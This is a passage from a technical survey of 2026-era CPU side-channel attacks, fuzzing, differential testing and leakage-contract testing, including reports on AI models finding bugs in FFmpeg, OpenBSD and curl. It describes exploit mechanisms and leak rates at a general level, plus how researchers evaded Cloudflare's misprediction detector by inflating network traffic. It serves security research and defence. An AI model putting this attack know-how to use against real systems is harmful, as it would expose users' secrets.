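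The researchers built a complete attack only on Zen 2. It read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In a separate set of ten runs, it located the file containing the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) five times. The runs took 18 minutes on average.

AMD told Trujillo and Yan that it planned a kernel patch. According to CybersecAsia, AMD also said the problem appeared to be related to how Linux integrates safe-ret. In its security announcement *TONTOU* (2026), Intel classed the behaviour with older attacks that its existing guidance covers and announced no additional guidance. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections don't stop the attack. Arm, whose processors they did not test, replied that it does not actively protect against this kind of leakage.

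Researchers at VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa disclosed the **Branch Target Reuse** attack on 29 September. It concerns just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs and reuse the memory when they no longer need the code. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that processors execute the new code correctly but don't necessarily delete predictions from the old code. A stale prediction can send speculation into the middle of the new code, where it may skip a safety check or start partway through an instruction, giving the same bytes a different meaning.

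Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that every Intel, AMD and Arm processor VUSec evaluated was affected. The two complete exploits work on Intel processors and use small filter programs that unprivileged users may load into the Linux kernel. VUSec gives a leak rate of 8 bytes per second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives up to 5.7 kilobytes per second, but the researchers' own figure is more authoritative. The exploit doesn't have to scan all of memory, because it follows the kernel's list of running programs to the one that holds the password hash. IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* reports that the exploit takes an average of three minutes on one Intel core design and five on another.

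The attack was less successful against other software. In the Firefox browser, stale predictions survived on Intel processors, and VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full exploit. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, the compiler's activity wiped the predictions before the researchers could use them.

Hardware vendors replied that software should use the processors' existing command for clearing indirect-branch predictions. Linux developers did so in July, before the disclosure. Their fix clears the predictions before reusing memory for new code, except for programs above a certain size. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-64508* explains that this exception is safe because the filters open to unprivileged users are always much smaller, and the kernel issues a warning if that stops being true. Oracle randomized the location of compiled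 code. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, considered clearing predictions but prioritized keeping different websites in separate processes.

RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may build processors for. Many people thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre, according to *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), a paper from the German security research centre CISPA. The paper examined all the commercially available RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. One attack read arbitrary kernel memory, at 338 bytes per second according to *RISC-V Processors Found Vulnerable to Spectre Attacks*, a news digest from ThreatCluster. Compilers and operating systems had few defences for these chips. The instruction set also has no dedicated instruction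 for halting speculation, so the researchers measured which existing instructions happen to halt it. Linux developers accepted several of their patches.

Apple's processors are not exempt either. Rong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *iEnFlow*, demonstrated a variant 1 attack on them.

### How serious the leaks are in practice

These attacks are slow, and all three 2026 exploits need code already running on the machine to read kernel memory. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* points out that Branch Target Reuse can't steal a password remotely, and that it extracts a hash, which the attacker still has to crack. Copying the test machine's 16 gigabytes of memory at the TONTOU rate would take about a century.

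Some attacks are faster. VMScape, which SecurityWeek reported, runs inside a virtual machine and reads the memory of the software running that machine. It extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

| Attack | Processor | Leak rate | Time to read one megabyte | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB/s | 3 minutes | *Branch Privilege Injection* |
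| Spectre on RISC-V | SiFive or T-Head | 338 bytes/s | 49 minutes | ThreatCluster |
| VMScape | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes/s | 9 hours | SecurityWeek |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel | 8 bytes/s | 35 hours | VUSec |
| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | 51 hours | Trujillo and Yan |

A low leak rate protects large amounts of data much better than it protects a short secret. An attacker who knows where a 32-byte encryption key is stored can read it in about six seconds at the TONTOU rate. Most of the work is finding the key. On Zen 2, Trujillo and Yan needed a median of nine minutes just to work out where the kernel had placed its code and data.

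Intel argues that TONTOU needs no further action, partly because it has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan did not build one either. They got their Intel results from kernel code they wrote for the purpose, whereas a real attacker would have to find suitable instructions already in the kernel. They consider this realistic, citing a usable disclosure gadget that earlier researchers found in a version of Linux. The evidence shows that Intel's protections can fail, but not yet that an attacker could steal data this way from an ordinary Intel machine.

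Intel and AMD took the same position on an earlier attack. Both declined to add defences, saying that software written according to their guidance was already safe (InfoQ, 2021). This leaves programmers responsible for preventing leaks, and many of them have never read the guidance.

Defences also slow down every user, including the great majority who are never attacked. *STBPU* (2021), a proposal for a safer branch predictor, cites overheads as high as 440% for Intel's early updates, which would make a program take more than five times as long. That was an extreme case, but the options against TONTOU have drawbacks too. Clearing all indirect-branch predictions whenever a program calls the kernel would greatly reduce performance, according to Trujillo and Yan, and blocking interrupts while the kernel runs would make the system unresponsive.

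The risk depends mostly on who can run code on the machine. Someone who already runs programs on a personal laptop often has easier ways to steal data. But web browsers run code from every site the user visits, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) notes that the original Spectre demonstrations included one in JavaScript, the language of web pages. Cloud companies also run different customers' programs side by side. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes how researchers extracted a login token from another program on one such service. Cloudflare had a detector that looked for unusually many mispredictions relative to other processor activity and isolated suspicious programs. The researchers generated heavy network traffic, which raised the other activity until the ratio fell below the alarm threshold. They could then keep their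 program running for hours, long enough to finish the leak.

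## Fuzzing and differential testing

Fuzzing is automated testing with a very large number of generated or mutated inputs, usually guided by feedback from earlier runs. A fuzzer can run continuously and will try inputs that no ordinary user would send, such as a video file with some of its bytes scrambled. Fuzzing requires much less insight than reasoning about how a processor works, which is how Project Zero's researchers found Spectre variant 2.

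### The coverage-guided loop

The usual feedback is coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have executed. Oleksenko, Trach and colleagues (2019), in *SpecFuzz*, define it as the share of possible jumps between blocks of code that at least one test has taken. A coverage-guided fuzzer works in a loop:

1. The tester supplies seeds, which are sample inputs such as a few short video files.
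2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or by deleting, swapping or copying some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which code executed.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input and reports a bug. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. It discards most other inputs.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the larger collection of seeds.

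Testers also write a small wrapper, the fuzz target, that passes each input to the code under test. The compiler project LLVM requires a fuzz target to accept any input, including empty and huge ones, and to behave as deterministically as possible. If the target made random choices, the fuzzer couldn't determine whether the input caused a new path through the code.

An example shows how much the feedback helps. Many file formats begin with a fixed four-byte marker, and a program may reject any file that lacks it. Four bytes have 256⁴ possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, an input with the right first byte reaches the code for the second check. The fuzzer detects that this code is new, so it keeps the input and only has to find the next byte. If it steps through the 256 values of each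 byte in turn, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. At 100 inputs a second, that takes about ten seconds instead of 16 months.

But if the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as one with none, so the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. Some fuzzers therefore split such comparisons into smaller steps.

The crash rate in coverage-guided fuzzing doesn't estimate the probability of failure in use, because the fuzzer builds new inputs from its own earlier discoveries and they don't follow the distribution of inputs that the program receives from users. Ten crashes in a million fuzzed inputs don't imply a crash rate of one in 100,000 for users. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't give a valid upper limit on users' crash rate after a million fuzzed inputs without a crash.

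### Oracles when nobody knows the right answer

A fuzzer needs an oracle that doesn't require the correct output, because nobody has worked that out for millions of scrambled files. The simplest is to check for a crash, since most programs should never crash on any input. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a program can read a few bytes past the end of an array and carry on with whatever was there. AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector, catches such errors by surrounding each block of memory with forbidden zones and adding checks to the program's memory accesses. If an access falls in a forbidden zone, AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports the error.

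Neither oracle detects a wrong answer that a program returns without any sign of failure. Differential testing can, by running the same input through two implementations that should agree, such as two compilers or two programs that read the same file format. If the results differ and the specification allows only one, at least one implementation is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because separately written programs can share failures, as Knight and Leveson found. Testers can also compare two runs of one system that should give the same result, so they don't need a second implementation.

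### How many conditions have to coincide

Some faults appear only when several conditions hold at once, such as a particular browser setting together with a particular type of file. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, so combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, uses a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible configurations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values, and 13 cover every triple, because each test covers 120 triples.

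This works only if real faults take few conditions to trigger. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compiled failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database system. The share of failures that a single condition could trigger ranged from 29% in the browser to 68% in the NASA system. For up to two conditions the range was 70% to 97%, and for up to three it was 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six conditions.

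These figures are good evidence for testing pairs and triples, but weaker evidence that no fault needs more than six conditions. A fault that needs eight would rarely occur, so it would rarely appear in failure reports. The number of tests also grows quickly with the size of the combinations. If each setting has five possible values, covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests, but covering all combinations of six takes at least 15,625.

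The tester also has to list the settings and values in advance. The hash function from the first section fails under a single condition, when the hash code is −2³¹, but a t-way test suite would find the failure only if the tester had listed that value.

### Zenbleed

Nobody had listed the conditions that trigger Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. The flaw involves 256-bit registers, which are small stores inside the processor. Basic operations such as measuring the length of text use these registers, so passwords and encryption keys pass through them constantly.

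The vzeroupper instruction sets the upper half of the registers to zero. To save work, the processor marks the upper half as zero instead of writing zeros, and frees the physical storage for other data. If the processor ran vzeroupper speculatively on a wrong path, it has to undo this, and Zen 2 could do so by only removing the mark. By then, another program might have put its own data in the freed storage, and that data would appear in the register.

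The Zenbleed bug occurs only if the processor applies a certain optimisation for merging registers, then reassigns a register's storage, then mispredicts a vzeroupper instruction, all within a short window. Processor makers fuzz their chips extensively but had missed it. Tavis Ormandy of Google found it by fuzzing, and in *Zenbleed* he credits two changes to the usual approach.

A processor has nothing quite like code coverage, so he used performance counters, which are built-in counts of internal events, as feedback for his fuzzer. With this feedback, the fuzzer found instruction sequences that trigger the merge optimisation, although he had given it no information about that optimisation.

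Ormandy also needed an oracle, a way to tell whether the processor had run a program correctly. A crash doesn't show that the processor is faulty, because crashing may be the correct result of a random program. Earlier testers had paired every random instruction with its inverse and checked that the processor returned to its starting state, but this is complicated for the large instruction set of AMD and Intel chips. Others had compared the processor with a second processor or a simulator. Ormandy instead generated a random program and made a copy with extra instructions that limit how far the processor can run ahead or reorder its work. The copy is slower, but both versions should finish with the same values in every register, and on Zen 2 processors the values differed.

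Ormandy reported the flaw to AMD on 15 May 2023. In his public advisory on 24 July, he warned that the attack needs no special privileges and works across virtual machines (Ormandy, 2023). His best version of the attack leaked about 30 kb per second from each core, enough to capture passwords as users logged in. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update.

Ormandy's comparison catches a fault only if the extra instructions change its effect. The Pentium's missing table entries would have produced the same wrong quotient in both versions. The comparison would also have missed Spectre, which leaves no wrong values in the registers. Zenbleed is related to speculative execution but, as Cloudflare points out, is not a side-channel flaw. Downfall, an Intel flaw made public two weeks later, also leaks register data, but Google (2023) credits its discovery to analysis of the processor's internals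 rather than fuzzing.

### Making mispredictions visible to ordinary detectors

SpecFuzz searches ordinary programs for code that an attacker could exploit through Spectre variant 1. The paper describes the attack as a read past the end of an array, which AddressSanitizer would normally catch. But the read happens on a mispredicted path, where software can't detect it.

Oleksenko and colleagues therefore simulated the misprediction in software. Before each conditional jump, the modified program saves its state and deliberately takes the wrong branch. It runs for up to 250 instructions, slightly more than processors of the time could execute speculatively, then restores its state and takes the correct branch. Because the program actually executes the wrong path, AddressSanitizer can report a bad read there. The simulation can also nest mispredictions, and it found some violations that required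 six nested mispredictions.

SpecFuzz detected all 15 short examples of vulnerable code, as did Spectector, a tool that analyses programs mathematically. Two tools that look for known patterns found 12 and 7. However, the simulation makes SpecFuzz slow. Across six widely used libraries, it tested between 23 and 560 times fewer inputs per hour than ordinary fuzzing.

The fuzzer SpecFuzz reported 2,155 potential vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. Most were probably harmless, because in 1,127 cases the address of the bad read didn't seem to depend on the input, so an attacker couldn't steer it towards a secret. The address did depend on the input in 589 cases, and most of the rest occurred too rarely to classify. Oleksenko and colleagues described three examples in detail but did not try to exploit them.

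The fuzzing results also helped reduce the slowdown caused by protecting programs against Spectre variant 1. Having the compiler protect every branch slowed one of OpenSSL's encryption functions by 22%. Removing the protection from branches that had passed the fuzzing cut the slowdown to 3%. Code that the fuzzer never reached stayed protected, so gaps in coverage made the program slower but not less safe.

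The branches that passed are a greater worry, because in the experiments a branch could qualify as safe after 100 executions without a serious violation. After 100 such runs, the rule of three only bounds the chance of a serious violation at about 3% per run, assuming the inputs are independent and drawn from the relevant distribution. An attacker would instead look for inputs that those runs missed.

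### Fuzzing a processor before anyone manufactures it

Engineers can't easily repair a chip after manufacture, so it is better to find leaks beforehand by simulating the design. A simulation also exposes every internal register, whereas tools such as Revizor have to infer leaks in a finished processor from its externally observable behavior.

*DejaVuzz* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer for processor designs and compares it with an earlier one, SpecDoctor. Both fuzzers try to make the processor run a short sequence of instructions by mistake, then check whether a secret leaves a trace that an attacker could recover.

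Triggering a misprediction is hard because the fuzzer must first train the predictor. The training code often has to occupy the same memory addresses as the attack code, and a random generator keeps creating conflicts between the two. DejaVuzz loads the training code, runs it, and then swaps in the attack code at the same addresses. It also tries removing each training step in turn and discards any that are unnecessary. SpecDoctor needed about 125 training instructions for each type of misprediction or error it could trigger. DejaVuzz needed an average of three or four for mispredictions, excluding padding, and none for errors such as forbidden memory accesses.

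DejaVuzz tracks the secret by marking the registers that the secret might have influenced. Existing methods mark too many registers. In one test, they marked nearly the whole processor, which made the marks useless. To avoid this, DejaVuzz runs two copies of the design on the same instructions with different secrets. If the secret could have affected a choice inside the processor but both copies make the same choice, DejaVuzz doesn't spread the mark through that choice. This differential testing can miss a leak when the two secrets happen to have the same effect. DejaVuzz measures coverage by the number of marked registers in each part of the processor.

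On BOOM, an open-source RISC-V design from Berkeley, the fuzzer DejaVuzz reached 4.7 times as much coverage over 20,000 rounds as the fuzzer SpecDoctor. It matched SpecDoctor's final coverage after 118 rounds and found its first bug in about ten minutes on average, whereas SpecDoctor took several days.

SpecDoctor's oracle was one reason for the delay. It compares the processor's final internal state for different secrets. In these runs it flagged 75 test cases, of which Xu and colleagues found that only 17 were real leaks. In most of the others, the secret was still in the data cache, but the attack code hadn't encoded it anywhere. SpecDoctor then spent nearly a week generating random instructions to extract the secrets, without confirming any vulnerability. DejaVuzz avoids many such false alarms because the designers label which stored data are still in use, though they have to write these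 labels by hand (212 lines for BOOM).

DejaVuzz reached 4.7 times SpecDoctor's coverage, but this is weaker evidence for coverage feedback than it looks. DejaVuzz introduced the coverage measure, and SpecDoctor was not built to maximise it. The full version of DejaVuzz also covered only 22% more than a version without the feedback. So even without feedback, DejaVuzz reached almost four times SpecDoctor's coverage, and most of the gain must have come from better ways of triggering mispredictions.

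The stronger evidence is the five previously unknown vulnerabilities that DejaVuzz found in BOOM and XiangShan, a faster open-source design. In one, XiangShan cut off the upper part of an illegal address, leaving the valid address of a secret. This vulnerability leaks data across privilege boundaries, while the other four, like Spectre, require a program that already has permission to read the secret. XiangShan's maintainers fixed all the vulnerabilities in their design. BOOM's maintainers left theirs in place for future research, and Xu and colleagues advise against using BOOM where security matters. Earlier mathematical analyses of BOOM, which used simplified models of the design, had missed three of the five.

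### What coverage doesn't measure

Coverage is an imperfect proxy for finding bugs because it only shows that the tests executed the code. Every test of Bloch's binary search ran the line that computed the midpoint, but that line failed only when the list had about a billion items. Xu and colleagues caution that higher coverage doesn't guarantee finding more bugs, so they compared the bugs separately.

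A fuzzer can't find a fault in code that it never runs. SpecFuzz reached 24% of OpenSSL's branches. A pattern-matching tool from Red Hat flagged 601 places in OpenSSL that SpecFuzz had not, nearly all in code that SpecFuzz hadn't reached. Nobody checked these places individually, so some may be false alarms.

One response is to guide the fuzzer with a measure closer to the failure. In *Lost and Found in Speculation*, Rostami, Zeitouni and colleagues (2024) mapped 9,048 paths in BOOM along which hidden internal data could reach a register that programs can read. Their fuzzer, Specure, measures coverage by the activity on these paths during a misprediction. They report that it explored the possible leaks 6.45 times faster than existing fuzzers and detected known vulnerabilities 20 times faster. It also detected an imitation of Zenbleed that they had added to BOOM, which has no instruction like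 vzeroupper. But Specure does not check side channels, so it would not detect an ordinary Spectre leak.

Even with a good measure, new discoveries take more and more fuzzing time. SpecFuzz reported 1,940 potential vulnerabilities in OpenSSL after one hour. Each later round lasted twice as long and started from the inputs collected in the previous one. The final round took 32 hours and reported 16 more than the 16-hour round before it. In an HTTP parser with fewer than 2,000 lines, SpecFuzz found 16 in the first hour and no more in the next 62. The easiest faults to trigger turn up first, which is also Littlewood and Strigini's explanation for repaired bugs. A long run without new discoveries may mean that few faults remain, or only that this fuzzer can't reach the others.

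### Language models and old bugs in fuzzed code

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious faults in programs that people had fuzzed for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model gets the program, its source code and an instruction to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, and runs the program to check. Separate copies of the model work on different files, starting with those the model ranked most likely to contain bugs. AddressSanitizer is still the oracle for memory errors.

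One of the faults was in FFmpeg, a library that most major video services use. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices, numbered from zero, and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It marks unused positions with 65,535, the largest number that fits into a table entry. Ordinary videos have a few slices per frame. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one has the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an unused position as part of that slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes. The fault had been exploitable since 2010.

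Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Coverage feedback is little help with a fault like this because a frame with 30,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with three, so nothing prompts the fuzzer to keep it and build on it. Someone who reads the code can see that the slice counter and the table have different limits and work out the input that triggers the fault.

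The model found another fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in code that dates from 1998. To crash the machine, an attacker has to send a packet number that passes two seemingly incompatible checks, one for being below one limit and one for being above another. OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives the right result for every packet number in normal traffic. But a number about 2³¹ away from the expected range makes both subtractions overflow, so it passes both checks.

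PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for working patches, so the bug was almost certainly real. The count of five million comes only from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues concede that the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

The run that found the OpenBSD crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The whole search took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

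Some of Mythos Preview's findings also involved fuzzing. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) credits the model with finding a memory error in an FFmpeg audio decoder but describes the trigger as a fuzzed input. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) does the same for a second decoder. Fuzzing could therefore have found some of the bugs credited to the model.

Anthropic publishes running totals for all its models' findings in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures:

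| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but this rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. Anthropic also engaged the firms itself. A finding counts as confirmed even if the maintainers already knew about it or don't intend to fix it. Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without this review. The 629 patches are the strongest evidence of real bugs, although the number lags because repairs take time.

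Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that only a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop", plausible but wrong and time-consuming to check. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview and other models to help fix what it called an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs. According to PPC Land, Mythos Preview was credited with 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. This count is more convincing than a list of candidates because Mozilla had to fix the bugs in its own product. The same release also fixed bugs that Mozilla had found by fuzzing and human inspection.

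The result for curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, was much more modest. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug with no security impact. ThreatCluster reports that the accepted vulnerability was rated "low" severity, but also that Stenberg was seeing many high-quality reports from researchers who use AI.

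One in five is far below the 94% that the outside firms confirmed, but five findings are too few to estimate a rate, and curl's team applied a stricter test. Curl is one of the most heavily fuzzed and audited C programs, according to Random Chaos' *Curl's Daniel Stenberg* (2026), so the list may be short because earlier testing had left few vulnerabilities to find. The model may also have missed some, and unlike a fuzzer's coverage figures, the list doesn't show which code the model examined closely.

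## Testing and proving processors against a leakage contract

A leakage contract formally states what information a processor is allowed to reveal through side channels when it runs a program. Testers lacked such a rule when they missed Spectre. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives an informal example in which every multiplication may reveal its second operand and every memory access may reveal its address.

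Programmers can also rely on such a rule to keep secrets from leaking on any processor that complies, as long as their program keeps the secrets out of those operands and addresses. Cryptographic programmers had long followed similar rules, such as never branching on a secret. Reineke points out that these rules amounted to a contract, and that Spectre showed modern processors did not satisfy it.

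### Contract traces and violations

A contract's *observation clause* lists the information each instruction exposes, such as the address a load reads. Its *execution clause* lists the kinds of speculation that may have visible effects, such as following the wrong side of a conditional branch. A simulator runs a program on a given input, applying both clauses, and produces a *contract trace*, the sequence of everything the processor may reveal during that run. A *hardware trace* records what an attacker can measure, such as which parts of the cache the program used.

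Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, define compliance as a condition on pairs of runs. For every program, every pair of inputs, and every starting state of the caches and predictors,

same contract trace ⟹ same hardware trace

A violation is a program and two inputs that produce the same contract trace but different hardware traces from the same starting state. An attacker can then tell apart two inputs that should look identical.

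With this oracle, testers don't need to know the correct timing of any program or how the processor works inside, because they compare contract traces only with other contract traces and hardware traces only with other hardware traces. Ormandy also compared two runs on one processor in his test for Zenbleed, but he used the same data in both and looked at the registers, whereas these testers use different data and look at the side channel.

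### One program under two contracts

The contracts CT-SEQ and CT-COND have the same observation clause, which exposes the address of every load and store and the position of every instruction in the program. CT stands for constant-time programming, a style of writing code so that secrets don't affect its timing. CT-SEQ applies the clause only to instructions that the program really executes, so the processor may speculate, but the speculation must not reveal anything more. CT-COND also applies the clause to instructions on the wrong path after a mispredicted conditional branch.

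The following program is adapted from the Revizor paper. It uses two arrays of one-byte entries, which start at addresses 1,000 and 2,000.

1. Read entry x of the first array.
2. If y is 10 or more, stop.
3. Read entry y of the second array.

Suppose a tester runs the program with x = 10 and y = 100, then with x = 10 and y = 200. The program stops at step 2 both times. But if the processor wrongly predicts that the program will continue, it speculatively reads the second array. The table leaves out the instruction positions, which are the same in both runs.

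| Input | CT-SEQ trace | CT-COND trace | Addresses fetched into the cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = 100 | 1,010 | 1,010 and 2,100 | 1,010 and 2,100 |
| y = 200 | 1,010 | 1,010 and 2,200 | 1,010 and 2,200 |

The CT-SEQ traces match but the cache contents differ, so the processor violates CT-SEQ. The CT-COND traces differ, so this pair of inputs can't show a violation of CT-COND. A processor with Spectre variant 1 therefore violates CT-SEQ but may comply with CT-COND. Testers can use this to filter out known leaks. Once they have found variant 1, they switch to CT-COND, where any violation must have another cause.

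### How Revizor tests a finished processor

Revizor is a tool for testing Intel processors, whose internal designs are secret. Its method, model-based relational testing, works as follows:

1. Revizor generates a short random program, with eight instructions at first. Jumps only go forward, so the program always ends, and all memory accesses stay within one or two 4-kilobyte pages.
2. It generates random inputs, 50 at first, which set the starting values of the registers and memory.
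3. It runs the program on each input in a modified emulator to collect the contract traces. Under CT-COND, the emulator also simulates mispredicted branches, much as SpecFuzz does.
4. It runs the program on each input on the real processor. Beforehand it fills the first-level data cache with its own data, and afterwards it checks which of the cache's 64 sets have lost some of that data.
5. It groups the inputs by contract trace, discards groups with only one input, and compares the hardware traces within each group.
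6. If two traces in a group differ and the difference survives further checks, it reports a violation and removes instructions from the program until only those needed for the leak remain.

An input is useful only if another input has the same contract trace, which rarely happens by chance. Suppose a program makes three memory accesses, and the input determines which of 64 cache lines each one uses. Two random inputs match with probability 1 in 64³, or 1 in 262,144, so the 1,225 pairs among 50 inputs would almost never include a match. If each access has only four possible destinations, the probability is 1 in 64, and about 19 pairs would match. Revizor therefore makes its inputs less random, although it then tests a smaller range of values.

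Measurements on a real processor are noisy, so Revizor uses a single core, turns off interrupts, repeats each measurement 50 times and ignores any trace that appears only once. It can't reset the branch predictor directly, so each input trains the predictor for the next. If the 100th and 200th inputs produce different traces, the cause may be this training rather than a difference in their data. To check, Revizor runs each input in the other's position and discards the mismatch if both inputs give the same trace when run in the same position.

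Some of the traces that appear only once could be real but rare leaks. Oleksenko and colleagues accepted that they might miss these leaks because someone has to investigate every reported violation by hand, and traces that appeared only once proved very hard to reproduce.

### Leaks found on commercial processors

Oleksenko and colleagues tested two generations of Intel processors, Skylake and Coffee Lake. They measured how long Revizor took to find a first violation of CT-SEQ, averaged over ten runs.

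| Leak | How it arises | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectre variant 1 | Mispredicted conditional branch | 4 min 51 s |
| MDS | Leftover data in the processor's internal buffers | 5 min 35 s |
| LVI-Null | Weakness in the hardware repair for MDS | 7 min 40 s |
| Spectre variant 4 | Load that runs before an earlier store to the same address | 73 min 25 s |

These times are short for flaws that processor makers had missed for years. The Revizor paper attributes them to the number of different programs that expose such leaks, since a tester needs to find only one. Ordinary software rarely leaks in a way that anyone would notice, but short random programs confined to a little memory leak often enough that a tester with a suitable oracle and a desktop computer can find an example within minutes.

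These times probably overstate the method's speed, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They tested each leak with a selection of instructions that could produce it, and for MDS and LVI-Null they also arranged the memory so that the first access would trigger a special internal routine. Revizor also found leaks that nobody had described. In one, the processor mispredicts a branch while a division is still running, and the wrong path uses the result of the division as an address. The access leaves a trace in the cache only if the division finishes before the processor detects the misprediction. The cache therefore reveals information about how long the division took, which depends on the numbers being divided. CT-COND doesn't permit this timing leak. The researchers did not report it to Intel because existing defences already blocked it.

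Revizor also tested an assumption behind two published defences, that a store cannot change the cache while still speculative. It found no violation on Skylake but found a counterexample on Coffee Lake.

Reineke describes a 2023 version of Revizor that skips programs in which no speculation occurs and constructs inputs that are certain to share a contract trace. It found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. In the same year, Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues extended the method to exceptions, which occur when an instruction can't complete normally, for example because it divides by zero. The original Revizor altered its programs to avoid them. Hofmann's team started with a simple contract and, whenever a test revealed a leak that the contract didn't predict, added that leak to the contract and tested again. This gave them a systematic description of what the processors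 do speculatively after an exception, and they also discovered three vulnerabilities.

*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) describes a further extension that checks for leaks between virtual machines or from the operating system's kernel to ordinary programs.

### Testing proposed defences in a simulator

Researchers usually try out a new defence against Spectre in a simulator, long before anyone builds it into a chip. *AMuLeT* (Fu, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adapts Revizor to test defences at this stage. It keeps Revizor's program generator and contract simulator but reads the hardware trace directly from the simulated processor. By default, the trace consists of the final contents of the data cache and the TLB, a small store of recent address translations.

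Starting the simulator accounted for 96% of the running time. AMuLeT restarts it once per program instead of once per input, which cut the time per program from 159 seconds to 12.

Fu and colleagues used AMuLeT to test each of four published defences with 20,000 programs and 140 inputs per program, or 2.8 million test cases per defence. It found contract violations in all four, within three seconds on average for InvisiSpec, CleanupSpec and SpecLFB, and after about three hours for STT. Further analysis and testing identified nine flaws, six of them previously unknown. Three of those six were programming errors in the simulated versions of the defences and would not necessarily reappear in a chip.

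InvisiSpec had both kinds of flaw. It is supposed to hide speculative loads from the cache, but when part of the cache was full, its code removed an existing entry to make room for one. The missing entry revealed the load's address. Fu and colleagues fixed this with a small patch and tested another 20,000 programs without finding a violation. By the rule of three, the chance that a random program reveals a leak is at most about one in 6,700.

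They then reduced the number of registers that track unfinished cache requests from 256 to two, which made requests much more likely to compete for a register, and violations appeared again. A speculative load could occupy one of these registers and delay a legitimate load, and an attacker could measure the delay. This flaw is in InvisiSpec's design, so patching the code doesn't remove it. The earlier run had found no violations because the flaw was hard to trigger with 256 registers and very short programs.

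The result for SpecLFB depends on the choice of contract. Its code left the first speculative load in a queue unprotected, so that load could reveal a secret the program already held in a register. This violates CT-SEQ, which Fu and colleagues considered the natural reading of the SpecLFB paper's guarantees. Another contract, ARCH-SEQ, also allows leaks of every value the program loads during normal execution, so it protects only data that the processor reads speculatively. The violations disappeared under ARCH-SEQ.

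### Coverage feedback for open-source designs

Revizor can't measure coverage inside a closed chip, so it can only count the instruction patterns it has tried. For open-source processors, Geier and colleagues added a coverage-guided loop. Like DejaVuzz, their fuzzer runs two copies of the design on different data, but it measures coverage by the patterns of internal registers that differ between the copies. The best version also favours tests that produce rare patterns.

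The researchers assumed an attacker who can measure only a program's total running time, and tested two RISC-V designs from Berkeley. On Rocket, which executes instructions in order, they found no violation of CT-SEQ in experiments of up to a million iterations. They left out multiplication instructions, which would have produced violations almost immediately. Some of the iterations never reached the simulated processor, because the fuzzer discards inputs whose contract traces differ.

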